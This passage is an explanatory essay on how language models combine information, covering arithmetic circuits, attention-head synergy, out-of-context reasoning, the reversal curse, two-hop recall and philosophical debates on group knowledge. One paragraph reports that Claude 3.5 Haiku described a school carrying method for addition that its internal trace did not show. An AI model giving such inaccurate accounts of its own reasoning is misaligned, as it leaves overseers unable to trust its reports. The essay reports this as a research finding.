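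Researchers call the second head an induction head, although it depends on the first. Olsson and colleagues define it by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and make that token a more likely prediction. They worked out the two-step mechanism in small models. In a large model, a head that passes the behavioural test might work in some other way.

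Olsson and colleagues' larger hypothesis is that induction heads explain most *in-context learning*, meaning a model's ability to predict words late in a text better than words near its beginning. They measure it by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. In the models they followed through training, this ability improved sharply early on, just as induction heads formed. When they changed a model's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they describe the evidence for their hypothesis as only correlational.

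A plausible reason the ability appears suddenly is that searching for marks is useless until another head writes them. The way researchers score answers can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly, but that explanation is less plausible here because prediction error is a graded measure. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the heads form more slowly when the training texts are longer. It also cites evidence that in-context learning depends on the training data, for example on whether words come in clusters. This makes sense because repeating what followed a word last time is useful only if words recur.

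### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, completes "36+59=" with 95. To find out how, Anthropic researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons made of sparse features, much like the latents of an autoencoder. They then traced which features contributed to the answer.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path ignores size and combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (A third path, of intermediate precision, also helps with the size.)

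The researchers tested this by suppressing features in the model itself. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as we would expect if the last-digit path now added 9 and 9 while the other path still pointed to the nineties. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. The substitute also reproduces the neurons' output with an error of about 22%, so the trace probably leaves out part of the calculation.

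Combining the two paths is pooling. If a sum is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, its last digit provides log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information and its tens digit provides another 3.32. The two digits are independent, so together they provide the full 6.64 bits.

The synergy arises one step earlier. If we know only that the first number ends in 6, the sum is equally likely to end in any digit. The same is true if we know only that the second ends in 9. Together, the two facts determine the sum's last digit, so all 3.32 bits of information about it are synergistic. Exclusive-or is the same calculation with two possible digits instead of ten.

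As with exclusive-or, a single unit can't do this in one step. Suppose a unit has one weight for each possible first digit and another for each possible second digit, and is active when the total is above zero. To detect sums of 5, it must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both of those totals must be positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four weights, so added together they give the same positive amount. At least one of them must therefore be positive, and the unit will also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

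The model adds numbers using intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, much like entries in an addition table. It uses the same features for other tasks. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

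When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the trace showed the same parallel paths as before. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and nothing in training required those explanations to match what its own weights do.

This is one example, and the researchers asked for the answer in a single word. A model that writes out its working could use the school method, since each digit it writes becomes input for the next step. Small networks trained only on addition can learn to carry internally, with different parts handling different steps.

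### Many rules or one clock

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each favour certain answers. They studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. To find which components matter, they replaced one component's activation with its activation from a different problem and measured how the answer's probability changed.

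A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, and ordinary neurons in the middle and late layers produced the answer. When the researchers fixed everything outside this circuit of heads and neurons at its average activation, the model kept 96% of its performance on their measure. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to calculate the answers.

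Many of these neurons follow recognisable rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the score of every answer from 150 to 180, which includes the right one, 158, and 30 wrong ones. If another neuron raised the score of answers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would be raised by both, and further rules can separate those three. Each neuron raises the score of the right answer slightly, and the total determines the output. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. A match required only 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron and those that fitted the rule, so some of the descriptions are rough.

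Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a single procedure instead. They found that three open models represent a number by its position along a line and around four circles. The circles complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A point that moves along a line while it circles traces a helix, so they call the whole representation a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle, as if turning the hand of a clock:

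| Numbers per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, if read exactly |

The model only needs to read the last circle to within 18 degrees, or five numbers, because the circle for tens supplies the last digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku divides the work in a similar way.

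To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on one sum and inserted the helix version of a number from another. This raised the score of the other sum's answer by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for inserting the complete activations and 6.13 for inserting a general-purpose summary with as many dimensions as the helix. The helix did worse than that summary on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

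Both studies used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't alone explain why their accounts differ. The accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to angles near 180 degrees on the circle for tens will be active for answers that end in 5, and someone who looked only at that neuron would reasonably call it a rule. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features matter but think they are part of a more complex mechanism. Features in Claude 3.5 Haiku such as "starts with 9" fit the circles badly, which supports their view.

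The main disagreement is about whether the model first represents the sum and then derives the answer from it, or whether separate rules promote answers directly. Removing the helix for one of the inputs did about as much damage as removing that number's activations entirely, but this is compatible with both accounts, because separate rules could also use inputs represented as a helix. A more relevant result is that, at some layers of GPT-J, a nine-dimensional helix for the sum captured what the model used at the final position better than a general-purpose 27-dimensional summary. This is good evidence for an intermediate sum, at least in that model, but it doesn't show that every neuron that affects the answer uses it.

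On either account, no single neuron does the addition. The models also make mistakes. GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100, and Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 98%.

### A synergistic core

These studies start with one skill and look for the parts behind it. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) instead start by measuring synergy between components throughout a model, then test whether the most synergistic ones matter most.

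Researchers gave several open models, including versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, 60 prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt. At each token, the researchers recorded only the length of each attention head's output vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead recorded *experts*, which are blocks of neurons that the model uses selectively.

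For every pair of heads, they then measured how well the two lengths at one token predicted the two lengths at the next. They split this information into 16 terms and kept two: synergy that remains synergy from one token to the next, and redundancy that remains redundancy. They averaged each head's scores over all its partners, ranked the heads on each score, and subtracted one rank from the other.

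The heads that ranked as more synergistic than redundant were concentrated in the middle layers of every model, while the early and late layers were mainly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this with a similar pattern in the human brain. In snapshots of Pythia-1B from throughout its training, the pattern was absent at the start and formed gradually. The network's design stayed the same, so in this model the pattern comes from learning.

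The models' predictions changed more when the researchers switched off the most synergistic heads first than when they switched heads off in random order. The researchers also tested the models on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, after adding random noise to a quarter of the heads. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter, less for a random quarter, and least for the most redundant quarter.

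Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while allowing only half of its heads to change. Under reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training favours successful attempts, it improved more when the synergistic half could change than when the redundant half or a random half could. Under supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. They suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which needs synergy, while supervised training promotes memorisation, which any heads can support.

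### Does the score measure combination?

Recording only the length of a head's output discards most of what the head contributes. The outputs (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−3, −4) all have length 5, so the study would record the same number for each, even though they could stand for quite different things if networks represent features as directions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this as a simplification. The measure could miss the cooperation in the induction circuit, which depends on which word the first head has passed on, not on the length of its output.

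The target is also a problem. Riedl and Rosas require synergy about an outcome that matters for the task, but this score measures synergy about the heads' own next output lengths and doesn't take into account whether the model's answer is any good.

Unrelated heads can also score as synergistic, just as Anne's and Bill's unrelated facts did under the minimum rule. If two unrelated heads each have an output that is either long or short, with equal probability, and stays that way at the next token, the pair scores 1 bit of synergy. The study uses the synergy that persists between tokens, which is also positive for this pair.

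The study's methods section gives Williams and Beer's redundancy rule, but Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the minimum rule. The example gives the same result under both rules. A head may therefore score high because it varies independently of the others rather than because it combines information with them. Independent heads would also be harder to replace, which could explain why disturbing them does more damage. Repeating the analysis with a measure that treats separate facts as unique information would help distinguish these explanations.

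The location of the heads is another possible explanation. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while randomly selected heads come from all layers. If the middle layers matter more for mathematics for reasons unrelated to synergy, disturbing heads there will still do more damage. A better comparison would match each synergistic head with a less synergistic one from the same layer.

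Besides the blind spot from scoring heads in pairs, the analysis leaves out the ordinary neurons in the models it scores by attention head. Both rival accounts of arithmetic place most of the calculation in those neurons, and two numbers could combine entirely within them without affecting the synergy map.

The fine-tuning result rests on one model, with five runs for each choice of heads. The synergistic half beat the redundant half by about five times the typical spread between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. It beat the random half by only 1.4 times that spread. An ordinary t-test would give a p-value of about 0.04 for that difference, which is weak evidence.

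For each reinforcement-learning run, the researchers reported the best of several late checkpoints, chosen by accuracy on the same benchmark. Picking the best score raises every average, especially for runs whose scores fluctuate most. The two kinds of training also used different datasets, so the contrast between them may be unrelated to generalisation and memorisation.

Nobody seems to have replicated the study independently. Riedl and Rosas describe the synergistic heads as causally necessary for abilities that require integration, but their paper adds no new experiment on attention heads, and Rosas also co-wrote the original study. They conjecture that models should fail when an answer depends on combining separate considerations. Their example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. To test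 the conjecture, researchers could disturb the synergistic heads and see whether accuracy falls more on questions like this than on equally difficult questions that depend on a single fact.

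## What a model learns that no training example states

So far we have treated a language model's neurons, attention heads and layers as its parts. We can also treat the training examples as the parts and the trained model as the whole, and ask whether the model learns anything that no single example contains.

Suppose an unnamed city is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. That places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and its distance from a third usually settles which point is right. Each distance works like one of the compass bearings on the Palau.

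In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could identify places from distances it had seen only in training. They further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 examples, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and one of five places with labels such as "City 50337". The five places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed one, so no example could reveal the answer by naming a nearby city.

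Afterwards, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had learned when asked to pick a food eaten in the city, giving the right option an average probability of 57% even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

The model already had information about where Sydney is and what people eat in France, so the distances were not its only source. It also already had some representation of Paris that could supply all the distances. Linking the new label to that representation probably changed the weights less than memorising about 5,000 separate examples would have.

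### Coins, functions and parities

Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 four other tasks of this kind:

| Task | A training example | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a coin | It lands heads 70% of the time | Low accuracy, but the answers separated 70% coins from 80% coins in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | f(19) = 6 | f divides by 3 and rounds down | Could define most of the simple functions, but struggled with more complex ones |
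| Mixed functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no function name | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | X2 is 0 | 80% probability on the right values |

In the parity task, every variable is 0 or 1. As with exclusive-or, knowing only whether a sum is odd or even gives no information about any single variable in it. But suppose X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even, and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. The first and third facts imply that X3 is 0. The second then implies that X2 is 0, so X1 must be 1.

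GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than when it was trained on them. The researchers take this as evidence that the model works out the hidden fact during training, rather than recalling and combining the examples when asked. The comparison is uneven because training used up to 32,000 relevant examples, but going from 10 examples in the prompt to 200 hardly helped.

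Later work extends the finding to facts about the model itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models learned to follow a pattern in their choices, such as always taking the risky option. Some could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews evidence that models absorb more from sources that the rest of their training data has shown to be reliable. Nobody seems to have repeated the city task with 2026 models, so the 56% figure may well understate what current models can do.

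### How an imitator can beat everyone it imitates

A model trained to imitate chess players can play better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves. The training data did not include the rules, the board or the players' ratings. One model, trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, reached a rating of around 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them. A second model, trained on players rated up to 1300, also reached about 1500.

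The improvement depends on how the model chooses its moves. A language model gives every possible continuation a probability, and a setting called the *temperature* determines how closely its choices follow those probabilities. At temperature 1, it follows them exactly. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives one move a probability of 2/3 and another 1/3, it plays the first 67% of the time at temperature 1, 80% at 0.5, and almost always at 0.001.

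Suppose the model learns from three players who each blunder in a different position:

| Position | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Most frequent move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | blunder | best move | best move | best move |
| Second | best move | blunder | best move | best move |
| Third | best move | best move | blunder | best move |

Each player finds the best move in two positions out of three. A model that imitates them perfectly at temperature 1 also finds it two-thirds of the time, so on average it plays no better than they do. Near temperature 0, the model always plays the most frequent move, which is right in all three positions. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if the players are equally likely to supply the example in any position, exact imitation can't beat the best of them, but sampling at a low temperature can, because it amounts to a majority vote.

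The real models exceeded their rating limits only at low temperatures. The model with the limit of 1000 chose the top-ranked move of Stockfish, a strong chess program, 23% of the time at temperature 1 and 30% of the time at 0.001. The lower temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average but by more than five in some positions, as we would expect if lowering the temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders.

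Errors cancel only when they differ. If players 1 and 2 make the same blunder in the first position, it becomes the most frequent move, and the low-temperature model plays it every time. But Zhang and colleagues show that the errors can all come from one player who sometimes moves at random, because the random moves rarely coincide.

A third model, with a limit of 1500, did not exceed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players' errors vary less, and they found that moves in common positions did vary less as the limit rose. They may be right, but the other two models also stopped at about 1500. A model of this size that can't see the board might not be able to play much better than that, however varied its examples are.

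### Learning from specialists

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of improvement *skill denoising* and add two other kinds. They simulated experts who write about a fictional world, which let them control exactly what each expert knew.

In the denoising experiment, each expert was given the right answer for only 20% of the facts, yet a model trained on 100 such experts was right more than 80% of the time. This works because each question has many possible wrong answers. If about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 scatter across the wrong ones, the right answer is the most common, even without a majority. It would fail on yes-or-no questions, where the 80 would all give the same wrong answer.

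*Skill selection* works even when people outside a field share the same misconceptions, provided that experts write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the mixture is right 90% of the time in both, while each expert is right only half the time overall. It doesn't need a low temperature. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, a model can outperform both only if

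E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well an expert does on a question, g is the share of the text on that question that the expert writes, and the average E runs over the test questions. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to write more about it. In their simulations, models came close to perfect accuracy from experts who each knew 10% of the facts, or even 1%, as long as there were enough of them.

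*Skill generalisation* means answering questions that none of the experts could, by combining a fact from one with a fact from another. This was much harder. The model knew nearly all the separate facts and had been trained on 80,000 examples of combining two facts, but it got only 34% of the new combinations right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Varied phrasing raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

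### From A to B but not back

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a more basic failure, in which language models trained on "A is B" often do not learn "B is A". A Hopfield network, by contrast, can recall either half of a pattern from the other.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their main experiment. They trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", always with the name first. When they then gave the model the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. (The reverse statement doesn't always follow, since "Tom is tall" doesn't make every tall person Tom. These descriptions each fitted only one person.)

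Word order seems to be responsible. When a model learns to predict the next word, a sentence that starts with the name trains it to get from the name to the film, but not from the film to the name. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) distinguishes this explanation from the possibility that models don't understand inverse relations, and finds that order is the cause. When models saw facts in both orders, the gap nearly disappeared.

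Other remedies change the training method. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on reversed text as well as the original, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their results on reversal tasks. Models that learn to fill in words hidden anywhere in a text also tend to do better on these tasks, although *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent work showing that they still fail on some reversals.

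These remedies may not give the model a single fact that it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that the model succeeded only when training required it to predict the name itself. Their measurements suggest that the model then stores the two directions as separate entries.

Newer models still have the problem in a milder form. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. A fact counted as recalled only if the model did well on all four questions about it, two in each direction. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones,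 but not when the model only had to recognise the answer among several options, so the models had the information but had difficulty retrieving it.

With written reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. It helped particularly with reverse questions, plausibly because it lets a model turn the question round. Asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model can list likely bands and check where each one first played, until it gets to Oasis.

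### Two facts that the model can't combine

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented couples. A model might learn from one example that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. They then asked the models the combined question about the other 243 couples.

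The models recalled the separate facts perfectly. They usually answered the combined question correctly too if they could reason in writing first, but they did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

The order of the layers does not seem to explain the failure. The model does have to find "Hay" before it reaches the layers that store where Hay was born, but if the facts were in random layers, they would be in a usable order about half the time, and the models would not have failed completely. The model still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the first facts into earlier layers than the second.

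They suspect instead that the model represents "Hay" differently as an answer and as the subject of a question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something similar in small networks trained from scratch. For a single question such as "Where was Hay born?", the lower layers find the city, and the upper layers only turn it into an output word. For the combined question, the lower layers find Hay, and the upper layers then have to look up the city. They could do this only for facts that had been the second step of some combined question in training, not for facts the model had learned only by themselves.

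When the upper half of the network was made to use the same weights as the lower half, the layers that look up facts ran twice, and the network could answer every type of combined question. Written reasoning has much the same effect, because once the model writes "Hay", the name goes back into the bottom layer as an ordinary word.

The models that Balesni and colleagues tested could sometimes combine two facts without writing out their reasoning when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded about 20% of the time when the first fact was invented and the second was a real one, such as who created a programming language. This fits the city experiment, where the model combined a new fact about City 50337 with an old one about French food.

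Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, ran similar tests on 15 open models with written reasoning switched off. They used questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" and only counted chains in which the model knew every fact. These are the results for versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron:

| Facts to combine | From the prompt | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
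| 4 | up to 81% | at most 12% |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

The scores from memory may even be too high. Balesni and colleagues warn that a model can answer questions about real people because the combined answer appeared somewhere in its training data. Detkov and colleagues removed chains with direct links between the entities in Wikidata, the database they used, but couldn't check all of the models' training data.

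Models can also fail when the facts are in the prompt. When the prompt listed the connections in a random network, the same three models named a point one step away 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models a prompt with three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them. The best models in the study, with 8 billion weights, scored about 50%, compared with 33% for random guessing. They lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

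### Premises without the conclusion

The identity of City 50337 and the birthplace of Russ's spouse both follow from the training examples taken together, with some geography added for the city. If each example were a member of a group, the group would have distributed knowledge, in the logician's sense, of both facts. Yet GPT-3.5 often learned the city's identity, while none of the models learned the spouse's birthplace well enough to answer directly.

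The difference may be that training favours a conclusion only when it makes the examples easier to predict. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris improves thousands of predictions about distances. But once a model has learned the two facts about Russ and Hay, knowing where Russ's spouse was born doesn't help it predict any of the examples. Similarly, being able to name Daphne Barrington when given her film doesn't help it predict sentences that start with her name. In chess, knowing the best move does help, because an imitator has to learn how often players choose each move, and the best move is often the most common.

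This can't be the whole explanation. The 450 combined questions in the training data did reward the model for putting two facts together, but it may have just memorised their answers.

A model can therefore contain every premise of a conclusion and still be unable to draw it. Training stores facts from separate documents in one set of weights, but doesn't combine them in a calculation. When the model writes down the intermediate step, it brings the facts together, as a deadlock-detection procedure does when it collects the programs' states. Until it does, the birthplace of Russ's spouse is only distributed knowledge, because nothing the model does depends on it.

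## Whether the whole can be said to know

In the minimal sense, a thermostat knows the temperature of a room, but most philosophers require more. On the traditional account, people know something when it is true, they believe it, and they have good grounds for believing it. A market price or a language model's answer can be true, and a record of being right may count as good grounds. It is harder to show that a market or a model believes anything, because a belief is about something and combines with other beliefs and with desires to produce action.

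The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that any theory with this consequence is false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He didn't argue for this claim about thermostats, but he did give an argument about a more plausible candidate for having beliefs, a computer that answers questions in Chinese.

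### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man in a story orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer no, even though the story doesn't include that detail, and the programs could do the same.

Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, and he follows the rules to pass back symbols that answer the questions correctly. With good enough rules, nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that running a program can't by itself produce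 understanding.

Searle's Chinese room knows things in the minimal sense, because it would have produced different symbols if the man in the story had enjoyed his hamburger. Searle claims that this kind of dependence isn't enough.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one component. The whole also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scrap paper, and it may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and do all the calculations in his head, and he would still have no idea that the story was about a hamburger. The system would then be part of him, so he thinks it couldn't understand anything he doesn't.

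This last step is doubtful, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Jack Copeland's example is modules in our brains that solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball. David Cole imagines asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would come from the program and its data and have nothing to do with Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand them is no evidence that nobody does. McCarthy (1990), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, compares the man who has memorised the rules to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions.

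Searle's inference looks weaker still when many people share the work. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. (Mickevich's hero concludes, much as Searle does, that simulated thinking isn't thinking.) Asking any one student wouldn't tell us whether the group understood the sentence. Cole makes a similar point about brains. If your neurons were conscious, each would find it implausible that together they understood English, but you do understand it.

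Searle anticipated the idea that a separate subsystem in him might understand Chinese. He replied that it would know only which squiggle follows which, whereas the part of him that speaks English knows what a hamburger is. He argued that saying the subsystem must understand because it gives the right answers assumes what is in dispute. The same reasoning, he added, would imply that his stomach understands, since somebody could describe digestion as information processing.

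The comparison with the stomach is unconvincing. The ordinary meanings of the Chinese words make sense of every answer the room gives, including answers to new questions, and nobody has found a comparable interpretation of digestion. But Searle is right that correct answers alone don't settle whether the room understands. The replies show that the room could understand Chinese although the man doesn't, but not that it does.

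### A verdict that every member rejects

Members of a committee understand what they are discussing, so the doubt about groups is whether a group has any beliefs besides its members'. Suppose a council of three agrees to build a flood barrier if and only if the risk of flooding is serious, a barrier would work, and the town can afford it.

| | Serious risk | Would work | Affordable | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
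| Anne | no | yes | yes | no |
| Bill | yes | no | yes | no |
| Dora | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three councillors oppose the barrier, because each thinks a different condition fails. But every condition passes by two votes to one. If the council votes on the conditions and accepts what follows from the results, it is committed to a barrier that none of its members wants. If it votes on the barrier itself, it rejects the barrier even though a majority accepts every condition for building it.

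The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases of this kind in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that groups can have attitudes of their own. A council that has to explain its decisions and build on them later can't keep accepting premises and denying what they imply. Taking a separate majority vote on each statement can produce inconsistent results, so the council sometimes has to accept a statement that most of its members reject. Predicting what the council will do next therefore requires knowing what it has accepted, which may differ from what its members think.

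The council's verdict still depends on its members' votes on the conditions, taken together, but their opinions about the barrier don't determine it. Here all three members answer no about the barrier, yet the council's verdict is yes. If all three had rejected the first condition, their answers about the barrier would have been the same, but the verdict would have been no.

The council needn't be lucky to be right when every member is wrong. If each councillor independently judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, and all three conditions are met, voting on the conditions gives the right decision 72% of the time, compared with 52% for a direct vote and 51% for one councillor. But voting on the conditions also leads to more wrong approvals. If exactly one condition fails, it wrongly approves the barrier 8% of the time, compared with 4% for a direct vote.

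A sceptic can reply that the council has adopted a policy rather than formed a belief. People can accept a statement for the sake of consistency while privately thinking it false, as all three councillors do. The example shows that the council's conduct can depend on a judgement that no member shares, but not that this judgement is a belief in the sense that matters for knowledge.

### A finding that everyone has forgotten

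In 2010 the philosopher Alexander Bird argued that the scientific community can know something that no living scientist knows. Povich describes Bird's two main cases in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*. Dr Q makes a discovery, hides the results and dies. Dr N publishes a discovery in a reputable journal and dies, and then everybody forgets it. No living person has either discovery in mind, but Bird says the community knows Dr N's, because scientists can look it up.

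On this account, a group knows something if it is true, the relevant members have access to it, and the group meets three further conditions:

- it produces statements, such as published findings;
- it has ways of making those statements likely to be true;
- it uses them in its actions or in further inquiry.

The group also has to be more than a collection of people. In *When is There a Group that Knows*, Bird argues that scientists meet this condition partly because they divide their work so finely that they depend on one another much as organs do. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, also argue that a group can know something that none of its members knows, provided that the group's structure for handling knowledge is working properly.

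Jennifer Lackey objected in 2014 that knowing something should make it rational to act on it. A group acts only through its members. If nobody remembers Dr N's result, an official who approves a drug that is safe only if that result is true is right by luck. The community therefore can't rationally act on the result, and so, she argues, doesn't know it.

Povich replies that Lackey's official merely acts in accordance with the result, because the publication plays no part in the decision. To act *on* the result, the community would have to use the publication. He imagines a computer system that checks old papers for sound statistics and passes good results to a second system, which recommends a drug, and an official clicks "approve". Dr N's paper then helps to cause the decision, although nobody is aware of its contents.

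Lackey also objects that the scientists might come to believe the opposite of what Dr N found, say so in lectures, and approve drugs on that basis. The community would then seem to believe the opposite too, and this belief should undermine whatever knowledge it had. Povich suggests that the new belief could be the one undermined, because the community had a reliable method available, searching the literature, and didn't use it, like a person who fails to consult their own memory.

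Lackey's own description, that the community is only in a position to know, seems to fit an unread paper better. Nothing the community does depends on the paper, just as nothing the deadlocked programs did depended on the deadlock. Povich's computer system would make what the community does depend on the result, so a community that had one would know the result, at least in the minimal sense. Bird could answer that people also know many things they aren't using. But a person can usually recall such a fact when it matters, whereas the articles that linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome were available to everyone and nobody connected them until 1986.

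In a review of Bird's 2022 book, Ross agrees that science accumulates knowledge but says it makes little sense to describe science as *believing* things. Anyone who accepts both claims has to give up the traditional idea that knowledge requires belief, at least for groups.

### Which part of a network is the belief?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, nobody has beliefs. They don't claim that memory does work this way.

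We ordinarily talk about beliefs as separate items. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also treat each belief as able to have effects on its own. Suppose a detective knows that the hotel where a butler claims to have slept is closed, and that the train the butler claims to have caught no longer runs. If the detective concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is a fact about whether he based this on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

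Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, with 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output, to judge 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which it had not seen. Each answer draws on many of the network's 68 connections, and each connection helps to store many sentences, as in a Hopfield network. The researchers trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and the researchers could not identify any of these differences as the added belief.

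Their argument has two premises:

1. Beliefs, as we ordinarily understand them, are separate states that can act individually.
2. Networks of this kind have no separate state for each thing they have learned.

It follows that nothing in such a network is a belief, and that the detective's question has no answer there.

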